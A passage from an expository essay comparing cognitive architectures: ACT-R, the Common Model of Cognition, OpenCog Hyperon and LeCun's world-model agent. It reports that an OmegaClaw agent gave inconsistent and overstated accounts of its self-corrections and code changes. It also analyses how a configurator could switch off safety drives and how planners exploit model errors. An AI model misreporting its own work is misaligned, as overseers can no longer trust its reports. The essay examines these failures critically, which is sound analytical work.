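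Because ACT-R's buffers hold so little, a model has to store many of its intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Whenever a rule clears a buffer, the chunk in it moves to declarative memory automatically. Disabling declarative memory would therefore impair an ACT-R model more broadly than disabling semantic memory would impair a Soar model, because the ACT-R model would lose track of its current task as well as losing its general knowledge.

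Practice would change the result of that ablation, much as chunking changes the result of deleting Soar's planning rules. ACT-R can merge two rules that fire in succession, and the merged rule skips any retrieval that linked them. In the example, it would go straight from seeing 5 and 2 to clicking on 3, without declarative memory. However, ACT-R has to learn the merged rule several times before that rule displaces the original pair.

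### Changing how fast memory fades

Declarative memory decides which fact to return, and how quickly, partly from how recently and how often the model has used each one. ACT-R summarises this history in a number called base-level activation:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the number of seconds since one past use of the fact, and d is the rate at which the effect of a use fades, normally 0.5. The time to retrieve the fact is

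retrieval time = F·e^(−B),

where F is a constant that sets the scale. The full equations add random noise and a boost for facts related to what the buffers currently hold. Without these, the retrieval time is just F divided by the sum inside the logarithm.

The table works this out for a fact that the model used 10 and 100 seconds ago, with F set to 1 second.

| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
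| Contribution of the use 10 seconds ago | 0.316 | 0.501 |
| Contribution of the use 100 seconds ago | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| Sum | 0.416 | 0.752 |
| Base-level activation B | −0.88 | −0.28 |
| Retrieval time | 2.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

A modeller gets from the left column to the right by changing one number inside declarative memory. The rules and the workings of every other module stay the same, so declarative memory is separately modifiable. The model's behaviour still changes, because it answers about a second sooner and anything else waiting for declarative memory can use it sooner.

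Because rules cannot read B, the change can spread only through what declarative memory returns and when. An engineer can at least list these routes in advance. But testing the module in isolation would miss changes in timing if the test checked only whether the module returned the right fact.

### Predicting a brain scan

In a series of experiments, Anderson and his colleagues matched ACT-R's modules with small regions of the brain. Researchers can therefore use ACT-R models to predict the results of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (2010), Borst, Taatgen and colleagues used an existing ACT-R model of multitasking to derive predictions for five of these regions before scanning any participants.

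The participants alternated between two tasks, entering one digit of a ten-column subtraction and then one letter of a ten-letter string. The easy subtraction required no borrowing. The hard one required it in six columns, so participants had to remember that they had borrowed while they entered the next letter. The easy text task showed each letter in turn. The hard one showed a word once and then hid it, so participants had to remember both the word and their place in it. In half of these trials they also listened to a story and later answered a question about it.

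According to the model, each hard task needs the problem state, which holds only one chunk and takes about 200 milliseconds to replace. If only one task is hard, its chunk can stay in place. If both are hard, the model has to swap chunks each time it switches tasks, fetching the old one from declarative memory. Activity in the regions for the problem state and declarative memory should then rise by more than the sum of the increases that each hard task causes alone. Sternberg's method relies on the same logic. Listening to the story does not use the problem state, so it should not change this pattern.

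Borst and colleagues predicted the scan from the times when each of the model's modules was busy. They assumed that a brief burst of activity changes the signal t seconds later in proportion to (t/s)^a·e^(−t/s). With ACT-R's default values, s = 0.75 and a = 6, this response peaks after 4.5 seconds. Adding the responses to all the busy moments gives a curve for each region. Only the shapes of these curves count as predictions, because their heights depend on a scaling factor, which Borst and colleagues left at 1.

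Every trial requires the same twenty clicks, but they are further apart in a hard trial. The curve for the hand region should therefore be lower and broader, with the same total area.

Ten of the thirteen students who took part provided usable data.

| Module and brain region | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Problem state: intraparietal sulcus | None when both tasks are easy, and a disproportionate rise when both are hard | Highest when both were hard, but disproportionate only in trials with the story; also active when both were easy |
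| Declarative memory: part of the prefrontal cortex | A disproportionate rise when both tasks are hard | Rose with difficulty, but not disproportionately |
| Manual: motor cortex | Lower, broader curves in hard trials, with the same total | As predicted |
| Visual: fusiform gyrus | More in total when subtraction is hard, slightly less when text entry is hard | More when subtraction was hard; no effect of text entry |
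| Aural: auditory cortex | Active only with the story, and slightly less so when the other tasks are hard | Active only with the story; the smaller effect was not statistically significant |

The result for the hand region is good evidence for the model's account of timing, because if harder tasks generally produced more activity, the result should have been the opposite. The evidence for the problem state is weaker, because the disproportionate rise was barely significant in trials with the story (p = 0.049) and there was no sign of it in trials without the story, although in the model the rise does not depend on the story.

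Borst and colleagues suggest two reasons why the region was active even when both tasks were easy. The region also handles visual and spatial information, so it may have responded to what was on the screen. Alternatively, participants may have used the problem state unnecessarily until the extra load of the story stopped them. Either would have masked the predicted pattern, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish between them.

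The model predicts less activity in the auditory region when subtraction is hard, because a delay in one module can affect another. It retrieves two facts from declarative memory for every word it hears. Hard subtraction keeps declarative memory busy, so the model misses some words and its aural module has less to do, although the aural module itself is unchanged. Participants answered fewer questions about the story correctly when subtraction was hard, as one would expect if the two tasks compete for memory. Someone who measured only comprehension might have concluded that subtraction interferes with hearing.

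### How much the modeller is free to choose

A modeller writes the rules for each task and can adjust numbers such as d and F. With that much freedom, an ACT-R model might match people's reaction times even if the mind had quite different modules. Borst and colleagues accept that behavioural data often constrain such models too little, which is why they made their predictions before the scans. They took the 200 milliseconds from earlier models, used the default values for the blood response, and did not change the model when some predictions failed.

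Their explanation of the failure in the declarative memory region is less reassuring. Earlier behavioural data had let them estimate only the combined time for fetching an old problem state and putting it back in its buffer. If fetching takes hardly any of that time, the model still predicts slow responses when both tasks are hard, but no longer predicts a disproportionate rise in activity in the memory region. They concluded that the framework had not required the prediction, so its failure did not undermine the framework. This defence is reasonable, but it also means that a success in this region would have supported the framework less than it seemed to.

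The list of modules is also flexible. Laird notes that it is fixed for any one ACT-R agent but varies between agents. Modellers have added a module that estimates short periods of time and another that learns settings for control parameters. Both can serve many tasks, so adding them revises the theory in a way that other experiments can test. Buffers for a single task, such as those that hold intermediate results in some ACT-R models of language, are harder to defend because ACT-R's explanations depend heavily on its limited storage. With a second buffer for problem states, the multitasking model would never have to swap chunks and would predict no interference. Laird explains that modellers add such buffers for real-world applications because the standard limits get in the way. This is sensible engineering, but an agent that works well with extra buffers provides little support for the claim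 that people have only the standard ones.

The brain regions serve more than one function. The intraparietal sulcus, for example, contributes to processing numbers and directing attention in space as well as to working memory. Borst and colleagues say that, over a long series of studies, these regions have been the best indicators of the modules' activity, but they do not assume that a region responds only to its module or that a module affects only its region. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus therefore does not show that someone is using the problem state, though a predicted pattern over several conditions can make it more likely.

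*Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* addresses this problem with a new mapping based on a meta-analysis of fMRI data. Even with better-chosen regions, fMRI would show only when a module seems to be active. Testing whether a person could lose the problem state and keep everything else would require lesions or magnetic stimulation, as in the experiment on judging patterns of dots.

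### Five components and a million ways to connect them

ACT-R and Soar have so much in common that Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition in 2017, as a consensus on what a human-like mind requires. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, procedural memory and long-term declarative memory. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the model as still evolving and deliberately incomplete, with sixteen assumptions about how the parts work. Most communication between the components passes through working memory. Procedural memory can examine and change all of working memory, but declarative memory can access only its own buffer.

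Agreement between architectures is weak evidence if their designers learned from one another, and Anderson and Newell worked at the same university. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioned the standard of evidence for this agreement. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) noted that researchers also have no agreed level of detail at which to list a mind's elements. Brain data offer a check that does not depend on agreement among designers.

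In 2021, Stocco, Sibert and colleagues, including all three proposers of the Common Model, carried out the largest such check in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*. They used scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of data from healthy young adults. The tasks covered seven areas, from mathematics to recognising emotions. Each component of the model corresponded to one brain region. For example, working memory corresponded to the prefrontal cortex, and procedural memory to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

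The method, dynamic causal modelling, estimates how strongly each region drives the others. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give the equation as

dy/dt = Ay + Cx.

Here y is the vector of activity in the five regions, and x is the vector of task events. A contains the strengths of the connections between regions, and C contains the effect of each event on each region. The temperatures in Simon's building follow the same equation without the Cx term, and the insulation of the walls determines the values in A. For this purpose, an architecture specifies which connections in A can be nonzero. The fitting procedure adjusts those connections to bring the predicted signal as close as possible to the recorded one.

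Stocco and colleagues compared the Common Model with six rivals that had the same five components:

- In three hub-and-spoke networks, every component exchanged signals with a central one and with no other. The hub was working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory.
- In three hierarchies, signals passed from perception through the memories to action. These differed in whether procedural memory came before, between or after the other two memories.

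The Common Model is similar to the network with working memory as its hub, but it also has a direct connection from perception to action. It fitted the data far better than all six alternatives, in every area and overall.

Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison using scans of 168 people at rest, and the Common Model again fitted best. By one measure, the odds in its favour were more than 10^250 to 1 against each of the other models. This measure assumes that everyone has the same architecture and multiplies the evidence from all the participants, so an average factor of about 31 per person is enough to reach that figure. Stocco and colleagues had used a more cautious method, which lets different architectures fit different people best. On the resting scans, this method gave a 96.4 per cent probability that the Common Model was the most likely of the seven to fit any given participant.

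Both comparisons could only rank the candidates they included. Five components allow 20 one-way connections between them, and hence 2^20, or just over a million, possible networks. In *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, Hake, Sibert and Stocco therefore inferred the network from the 200 participants' data. They drew a connection from one region to another if the first region's past activity improved predictions of the second's activity over those based on the second's own past alone. The resulting network agreed with the Common Model on 22 of the 25 possible connections, counting each region's effect on itself. It had direct links from perception and from action to long-term memory, which the Common Model lacks.

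This is better evidence for the Common Model than outperforming six rivals, because the method could have produced a very different network. However, the networks for individual tasks varied considerably, and Hake and colleagues pooled them to get a single network. They acknowledge that pooling assumes that the architecture stays the same across tasks. Bechtel (2023), in *Rethinking cognitive architecture*, rejects the search for a common architecture altogether, arguing that the brain processes information in several different ways, many of them outside the neocortex. His examples include the hypothalamus, which is not part of the five-region network.

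These analyses compare candidates that connect the same five components in different ways, so they don't test whether those components are the right ones. The Common Model could have outperformed the other candidates even if working memory were really two systems.

More recent work raises doubts about the method. In 2025, researchers checked how well the Common Model's network predicted activity in each region and found problems with some regions and some participants. They had chosen the regions on theoretical grounds, and a region that responds only weakly to a task may provide too little information about timing to identify the best network. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (2026) uses another analysis of Human Connectome data to illustrate how hard it is to establish that connectivity estimates are stable and replicable. Both results make the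 margin by which the Common Model outperformed its alternatives less informative, though neither shows that the model is wrong.

Studying one connection at a time also faces a more basic obstacle. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, which applied the Common Model to people with Parkinson's disease, notes that the estimate for any connection depends on the network around it. Adding a sixth region to the model could change the estimated strength of the links between the original five, even if the participants' brains had not changed.

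## OpenCog and Hyperon, whose processes are built to help one another

OpenCog's processes for logic, learning and attention all work on the same store of knowledge, so when one process makes no progress on a problem, another can continue from its partial results. In ACT-R, by contrast, a module returns one finished chunk at a time, and other modules have no access to the steps that produced it.

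The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has led this line of work since the 1990s. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Webmind, an attempt to run large numbers of pattern-recognising agents over the internet. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, put the knowledge in one central store and ran the cognitive processes over it. In 2008 the team released much of Novamente as open-source software called OpenCog. OpenCog was hard to scale up and use, and it ran much more slowly than the neural-network software that some developers wanted to connect to it. Around 2020 the team began to consider rebuilding it almost from scratch, and the result is Hyperon.

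### A store that contains its own programs

The central store in both systems is the Atomspace, a graph whose nodes stand for things and concepts and whose links stand for relations. Unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which joins two nodes, a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and other links. This lets the store hold a statement about another statement, such as "Ann doubts that Bob is nice." Nodes and links are both called Atoms and can carry numbers such as probabilities.

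Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, is new. Its basic operation is to search the Atomspace for a pattern. If the store contains "Sophia is a robot", the instruction

`(match &self ($x is a robot) (I know $x the robot))`

finds that statement, puts "Sophia" in place of the variable `$x`, and returns "I know Sophia the robot".

MeTTa programs are themselves Atoms, so one program can search and rewrite another, including the rules of inference. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, gives this as a reason for creating a new language instead of a Python library, since the system could not reason about rules written in Python. Unlike a Soar agent, which cannot examine its rules, a Hyperon agent can in principle read and change its own.

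This makes much of the system explicit, but an engineer still cannot read all of it. OpenCog can represent a cat with a single node, or with a pattern of activity across many Atoms, none of which means "cat" on its own. Hyperon can also send its pattern searches to a neural network as if the network were part of the Atomspace, an arrangement that *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) calls a "Neural Space". An engineer can read the network's answer but not the computation that produced it. And if programs rewrite the rules of inference, the system may no longer be running the rules that an engineer tested.

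### How one process can rescue another

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) describes the main processes in OpenCog at the time and how they might help one another.

| Process | What it does | How others can help |
|---|---|---|
| PLN (logical inference) | Chains together links that carry probabilities, forwards from premises or backwards from a goal | MOSES or the pattern miner can extend a premise in a different way |
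| MOSES (program learning) | Varies small programs and keeps the ones that work better | Clustering and blending can supply new concepts to build programs from |
| Pattern miner | Finds recurring patterns and extends them step by step | PLN can estimate which extensions are probable |
| Clustering and concept blending | Form new concepts from existing ones | PLN or MOSES can add links between the existing concepts |
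| ECAN (attention) | Gives each Atom an importance value, which spreads along links | Every other process adds links for importance to spread along |

OpenCog's working memory consists of the Atoms that ECAN currently rates most important. These ratings also help determine what the other processes work on.

In Goertzel's example, the system has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to infer from this that Bob is helpful. Goertzel gives no further details, so the people and numbers here are invented.

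1. PLN works backwards from "Bob is helpful". It finds that Bob is nice, but no link between being nice and being helpful. It could continue through other concepts, but each one leads to dozens more and none looks promising, so PLN is stuck.
2. The system translates the problem into a form that suits MOSES, which needs examples rather than premises. ECAN's ratings pick out 60 remembered people, and MOSES starts with a one-line program, "helpful if nice". It is right about 38 of them.
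3. MOSES tries variations on the program. "Helpful if nice and not in a hurry" is right about 54.
4. Nine in ten of the people who fit that description were helpful. The system translates this finding into a link with a probability of 0.9, which PLN can apply to Bob if it knows that he has time to spare.

Goertzel bases the translation on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a mathematical result that matches programs with logical proofs. He conjectures that two processes help each other most when they are similar enough to use each other's intermediate results but not so similar that they get stuck in the same places.

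Such close cooperation makes the processes harder to change separately. If a programmer alters how PLN represents an unfinished inference, the translation into MOSES's terms may stop working, even if PLN's final answers stay the same. Carruthers argued more generally that if one system can read another's internal workings, nobody can alter those workings without also altering the system that reads them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a monitoring system might work the same way whatever the details of the process it monitors. That is plausible for a monitor that only records how long a process has been running, but less plausible for MOSES, which has to continue PLN's work.

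### Cognitive synergy

Goertzel claims more broadly that general intelligence on realistic computers requires this kind of cooperation, which he calls cognitive synergy. He argues that each kind of knowledge needs its own learning process, and that each process eventually faces more possibilities than it can search without help from a process that searches differently.

He defines being stuck with a formula. For a process C,

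stuck(C) = 1 − max [g(P) × c₁(P) × e(P) × c₂(P)],

where the maximum is over all the patterns P that C might bring about in the system. The number g(P) measures how well P would serve the system's goals, and e(P) is the estimated probability that C can bring it about with the resources it has. The other two numbers, c₁ and c₂, measure the confidence in those estimates. Suppose that settling the question about Bob has g = 0.9 and c₁ = 0.9. If PLN has e = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.8, it is stuck to a degree of 0.94. If MOSES has 0.8 for both, its figure is 0.48. The formula uses the system's own estimates, so a process that overrates its chances won't register as stuck.

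Goertzel then measures the synergy between two processes by how often exactly one of them is stuck. Taken alone, this index measures whether they have different strengths, not whether they help each other. A chess program and a weather model would score highly, although neither has anything to offer the other. An inequality that Goertzel presents as a conjecture supplies what is missing:

cost of translating into B's terms + cost of solving with B + cost of translating back ≪ cost of solving with A.

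If PLN would need 200 seconds to reach the conclusion about Bob, and MOSES needs 20 seconds plus 5 for each of the two translations, using MOSES saves 170 seconds. If each translation takes 100 seconds, the translations alone take as long as PLN would, so there is no synergy, however quickly MOSES solves the problem.

So the idea is precise enough to measure, but Goertzel had not measured it. He described his application of it to OpenCog's processes as somewhat "hand-wavy", and noted that nobody had systematically studied the synergy he expected between clustering and blending.

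### Can belief formation be encapsulated?

Fodor had a more general reason to think that reasoning needs wide access to knowledge. He argued that people form beliefs much as scientists confirm theories, and that this process has two awkward features. It is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows could be relevant to anything else. For example, botany might constrain astronomy if someone found the connection. It is also "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole body of beliefs, such as its simplicity and how much of it would have to change.

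An encapsulated system could do neither of these things, so Fodor concluded that the systems that form beliefs are not modular.

Carruthers's reply relies on his looser definition, which requires only some outside information to be beyond a module's reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that this shows only that reasoning might be modular in a different sense from Fodor's, and that the original argument stands. This seems right, since Carruthers changes the definition but doesn't deny that beliefs depend so widely on one another.

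He separately argues that his weaker condition must hold because mental processes have to finish in a reasonable time, so each must be cut off from some of the information in the mind. But as Richard Samuels objected, a process can save time by leaving most of the information unread, even if it has access to all of it.

OpenCog works like this library. PLN may use any Atom, but ECAN steers it towards a small number of them. This makes inference feasible without encapsulating it even in Carruthers's weak sense. It does not fully meet Fodor's challenge, though. Importance spreads along links, so PLN will probably not consider a botanical fact that has no short path to a question about astronomy. PLN also could not determine the simplicity of the whole body of beliefs from a few important Atoms.

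The arrangement also makes PLN hard to analyse alone. Its conclusions depend on which Atoms are important at the time, which depends on what the other processes have recently done. A realistic test would have to reproduce that history.

### What eight parts out of ten can do

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) argue from cognitive synergy that if human-level intelligence required ten components, a system with eight might be severely impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything. They add that for any given task, a much simpler program built only for that task would outperform the six-component system. They explain that a component meant to work with many others has to be more flexible, and that in their experience, building one for OpenCog took more effort than building a similar stand-alone program.

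They infer that developers should not worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results, because two-thirds of an AGI system may be as useless as two-thirds of a brain. They use the number ten only as an illustration and present the whole argument as qualitative.

If they are right, ablation would be a poor guide to what each component does, because removing any of the ten would badly damage nearly every ability. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, described a similar problem in a comment on the post. Tests can reliably show that someone has trouble planning after a brain injury, but planning relies on many processes, and it is very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged in a particular patient. Simpler tasks would help separate these processes, but he pointed out that they are also the tasks narrow AI programs can most easily solve.

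Richard Loosemore, who had long argued that AGI is a problem of complex systems, thought the difficulty also arose inside each module. A slight improvement in behaviour might require such a large change in design that the developers never find it. He suggested judging a system by how it had acquired its skills. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skills and have the system reveal them gradually.

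Goertzel and Wigmore deny that they want to avoid tests, and write that they would welcome a good measure of partial progress. Even so, their argument means that poor results can't count for or against the design. One would expect such results both from a system that lacks two essential parts and from a system whose parts will never produce general intelligence together.

The hypothesis can be tested long before the whole system is built, because Goertzel's 2017 definition applies to two processes at a time. Developers can look for synergy between PLN and MOSES, for example. If many pairs achieved no more together than separately, it would be hard to believe that the complete set would show synergy.

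### Adding one mechanism at a time

By 2026, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel had become more optimistic about testing the parts. He still expects that twenty mechanisms might together perform far better than any nineteen of them. But he now argues that a worthwhile mechanism should improve at least some measures as soon as developers add it, even if it makes others slightly worse. Deliberation, for example, should help with very hard problems but may slow the system down when a quick reaction would do. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 picture of six components that can do almost nothing, and it makes the design easier to refute.

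He proposes to compare versions of the system with every combination of the mechanisms under study. The scores below are invented.

| | Without MOSES | With MOSES |
|---|---|---|
| Without PLN | 20 | 30 |
| With PLN | 25 | 60 |

PLN alone adds 5 points and MOSES alone adds 10, so the two together would score 35 if their effects added up. They score 60, and the other 25 points are due to synergy. A combined score below 35 would mean that they interfere with each other. Sternberg uses the same arithmetic, but he looks for effects that add up, as evidence of separate processes, while Goertzel hopes to find synergy. Each added mechanism doubles the number of versions needed to test every combination, so ten mechanisms would require 1,024 versions, and developers will have to choose which combinations to test.

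He also proposes replacing a component with one that already has the right answers. If an agent gets lost in a maze, the developers can give it a perfect map. If it then finds its way, the fault was in its own map, and if it still gets lost, the fault was probably in its planning. This can be more informative than removing the map, because without one the agent would fail whichever component was at fault. But the result could mislead if the planner had learned to compensate for a faulty map, as the warehouse robot's planner did for its faulty position network.

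After each round of tests, the developers would promote the mechanism, reject it or "park" it. Parking could let them reuse the 2011 defence, since they could say of any disappointing mechanism that it still needs a partner mechanism. This claim would be more convincing if they named the partner in advance.

### A formal diagram does not settle the matter

Even an exact description of the modules would not replace these experiments. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) proposes a way to describe and compare AGI architectures using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes combine. In this framework, an architecture specifies which modules exist, how they connect, what kinds of knowledge they can hold and what conditions any implementation must meet, but it leaves open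 the algorithms inside the modules.

They use a car assembly line as an illustration. The plan requires a wheel to be in position before its bolts are tightened. The plan is the same whether a worker tightens them one by one or a robot tightens them all at once. They apply the framework to several designs, including reinforcement learning and AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, but not to Hyperon.

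A particular agent is then a mapping I that assigns a real process to each module in the plan. The mapping has to respect the connections. If module f feeds into module g, then

I(g after f) = I(g) after I(f).

In other words, the behaviour of the whole follows from how the parts behave and how they are connected. This is useful, but it does not make the parts independent. The warehouse robot satisfies the equation both before and after the engineers correct its position network. The plan is the same in both cases, but the robot scrapes the shelves only after the correction. Someone could have calculated this by knowing exactly how both components behave, but not from the plan alone.

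de los Riscos and colleagues themselves keep the guarantees that follow from an architecture apart from the capabilities of a particular agent and from its measured performance. They list modularity among the properties of architectures, and leave room for agents to fulfil each property to different degrees. A diagram of Hyperon could thus show that PLN and MOSES are separate modules with a defined connection, but only tests of a running system could show how well either works without the other.

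### What Hyperon has demonstrated so far

Hyperon's first public release, Alpha 1, includes an Atomspace and the MeTTa language, according to *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*, a page on the project's forum. Another forum page, *Can regular developers actually use Hyperon, or is it too experimental?*, says that they can, although the framework is still at an early stage. The developers of a faster engine, the *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*, write that it could speed up important uses by thousands to millions of times, though this is a goal rather than a measured result.

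The most visible demonstration is OmegaClaw, software that runs language models in a continuous loop and gives them an Atomspace as memory. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls it the first product of the Hyperon research that an ordinary person can chat with. He describes a conversation with an OmegaClaw agent named Max about a mathematical paper on honesty, which Goertzel had written with the help of language models. Max objected that an agent cannot correct self-deceptions it cannot detect. As evidence, it cited seven beliefs it had earlier recorded about itself, five of which a colleague's questions had shown to be inflated. Goertzel accepted the objection and revised the paper.

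The objection is good, but the episode is weak evidence about the architecture. Max later said the colleague had caught two out of seven beliefs, not five, and Goertzel does not comment on the difference. He also writes that Max then modified its own code, but in the reply he quotes, Max says it had built the new checks but they were not yet running in its main loop.

Goertzel finds that Max has more of "a there there" than an ordinary chatbot. However, ordinary language models produce the dialogue, and he does not compare Max with the same models without the Atomspace, so it is unclear what the symbolic part contributes. He describes the Hyperon layer as thin and says that Max still lacks sophisticated control of inference and a way to create new concepts. Max is therefore a very limited test of cognitive synergy, in which processes cooperate.

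The experiments that could test it are still only planned. Goertzel and his colleagues worked out the procedure for adding mechanisms one at a time, but found that they did not yet have the set of tasks it requires. They have since specified ten environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual laboratory, and intend to have AI agents build them. Goertzel acknowledges that the mechanisms might fail to produce synergy.

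Meanwhile, systems that depend mainly on large neural networks have become much more capable. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues expected that no system centred on language models would reach human-level AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must explore unfamiliar environments, infer the goals and plan its actions without instructions in words. The benchmark does not cover all of general intelligence, but it requires several abilities that OpenCog's designers expected would need specialised, cooperating processes.

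## LeCun's proposal for learned modules around a world model

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent whose designers choose the role of each module but leave nearly all of its contents to training. OpenCog's developers, by contrast, also wrote the algorithms inside its modules. At the centre of LeCun's agent is a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will develop and what an action would change. LeCun wanted machines to learn more efficiently. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because someone who already knows how the world works can foresee the result of taking a bend too fast without trying it.

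The paper is a position paper without experiments, and LeCun presents most of its ideas as old ones in a new combination. It has six modules:

- The perception module turns sensor data into a representation of the current state of the world, which is a long list of numbers.
- The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts future representations. The agent has only one, so it can plan only one complex task at a time.
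- The cost module converts a representation into a single number, the energy, which measures the agent's discomfort. It consists of a fixed intrinsic cost, for basic drives such as avoiding extreme heat, and a critic that learns to predict later values of the intrinsic cost.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
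- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest total cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task and sets subgoals.

Both parts of the cost are weighted sums:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s).

Here s is the representation, each IC is a fixed drive, and each TC is a trainable one. The configurator sets the weights u and v. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a deep neural network trained by gradient descent.

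Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes "six separate modules", each differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a module's input would change its output and pass that information back to earlier modules. The actor needs this information to improve its plans, but passing it back also means that training aimed at one module can alter another.

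### One planning episode

Suppose the warehouse robot has to stop beside a shelf three metres ahead. For simplicity, let the representation be just the robot's position s, with cost (s − 3)².

1. The perception module encodes the camera image as s = 0.
2. The actor proposes two moves of 1 metre each.
3. The world model predicts positions 1 and 2.
4. The cost module assigns them costs of 4 and 1, for a total of 5.
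5. The actor calculates how the total depends on each move. Lengthening the first move lowers the total at a rate of 6 per metre, because it shifts both positions. For the second move the rate is 2. The actor multiplies these rates by a step size of 0.1, and so lengthens the moves to 1.6 and 1.2 metres. The predicted positions become 1.6 and 2.8, and the total cost falls to 2.0.
6. Further rounds bring the moves close to 3 and 0. The robot makes the first move, looks again and plans afresh.
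7. The short-term memory stores the states and their costs for training the critic.

Control engineers have long planned in this way with models they wrote themselves. LeCun's agent instead learns the world model and part of the cost function. It can also train a policy network to reproduce the resulting plans, and then act without using the world model. As in Soar, an experienced agent could therefore still handle familiar tasks if it lost its ability to plan.

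Step 5 works only if the cost changes smoothly with the actions. When it does not change smoothly, as in a choice between turning left and right, LeCun suggests other search methods. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" module because he does not specify how it would break a complex task into subgoals.

### Predicting representations without collapse

LeCun's world model does not predict images. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, and a planner rarely needs to know. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) therefore encodes both the present observation x and the later observation y, and predicts the second representation from the first. Its error, or energy, is

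E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)),

where s_x and s_y are the two representations, D measures the distance between them, and z stands for whatever x leaves open. If x shows a car approaching a fork, z might be 0 for left and 1 for right. The energy of the pair is the lowest value of E over all z, so it is low if either turn accounts for what happened.

An encoder that can omit details such as leaves can also omit everything else, a problem researchers call collapse. For example, suppose a ball ends up 0, 2 and 4 metres away in three clips. One encoder outputs these distances, and the predictor misses them by 0.2 on average. Another outputs 5 for every clip, so a predictor that always outputs 5 has no error. Minimising only prediction error would favour the second encoder, although a planner could not use it because every action would appear to lead to the same state. A model that predicts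 a single image from its input avoids collapse because the recorded image fixes the target.

LeCun's remedy is to reward representations for carrying information about their inputs as well as for being predictable. One method he recommends, VICReg, adds a penalty when any number in the representation varies too little across examples. If the standard deviation has to be at least 1, the constant encoder receives a penalty of 1. The distances have a standard deviation of 1.6, so the useful encoder incurs none and has the lower total loss, 0.2 compared with 1. VICReg also penalises correlations between the numbers, which stops an encoder from repeating one informative number many times. Training must also limit the information in z, or the predictor could get the answer from z without using x.

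### A fixed cost with a changing meaning

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. This cost is the most explicit part of the design because an engineer can read its formula, but the formula operates on representations that other modules learn.

Suppose the robot's encoder outputs two numbers, the distance to the nearest person and the distance to the shelf. The fixed cost rises steeply when the first number falls below 1. Engineers then retrain the encoder on more video, and the new version happens to output them in the opposite order.

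| Situation | Old encoder | Penalty | New encoder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 0.5 m away, shelf 6 m away | (0.5, 6) | High | (6, 0.5) | None |
| Person 6 m away, shelf 0.5 m away | (6, 0.5) | None | (0.5, 6) | High |

The robot now avoids shelves and ignores people, although nobody has changed the cost module. The training objective would not have prevented the swap, because a retrained predictor can be just as accurate with either order, and the variances and correlations are the same. The encoder fails Sternberg's test of separate modifiability because changing it changes what the cost module does. However, if the encoder is frozen, engineers can rewrite the cost module without changing the representation.

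A few terms could avoid part of the problem by directly reading a sensor such as a battery gauge. But planning requires estimating the cost of future states, and the world model has to predict the battery level in those states.

The configurator can also bypass the fixed cost by setting a drive's weight to zero, which removes its effect. LeCun recognises that complex adjustments of this kind could make basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control, and would confine the more flexible adjustments to the critic. He also allows the energy's gradient to train the perception module. Unless something else kept perception accurate, this training could reduce the agent's discomfort by making the module less sensitive to danger.

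### Plans that exploit the world model's errors

The actor looks for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, but that cost may be low only because the prediction is wrong. Suppose the actor compares 1,000 plans. The world model predicts the costs of 999 exactly, and the lowest of these costs is 2.0. The remaining plan leads through a glass door that the encoder does not represent. Its true cost is 50, but the world model predicts 1.5, so the actor chooses it.

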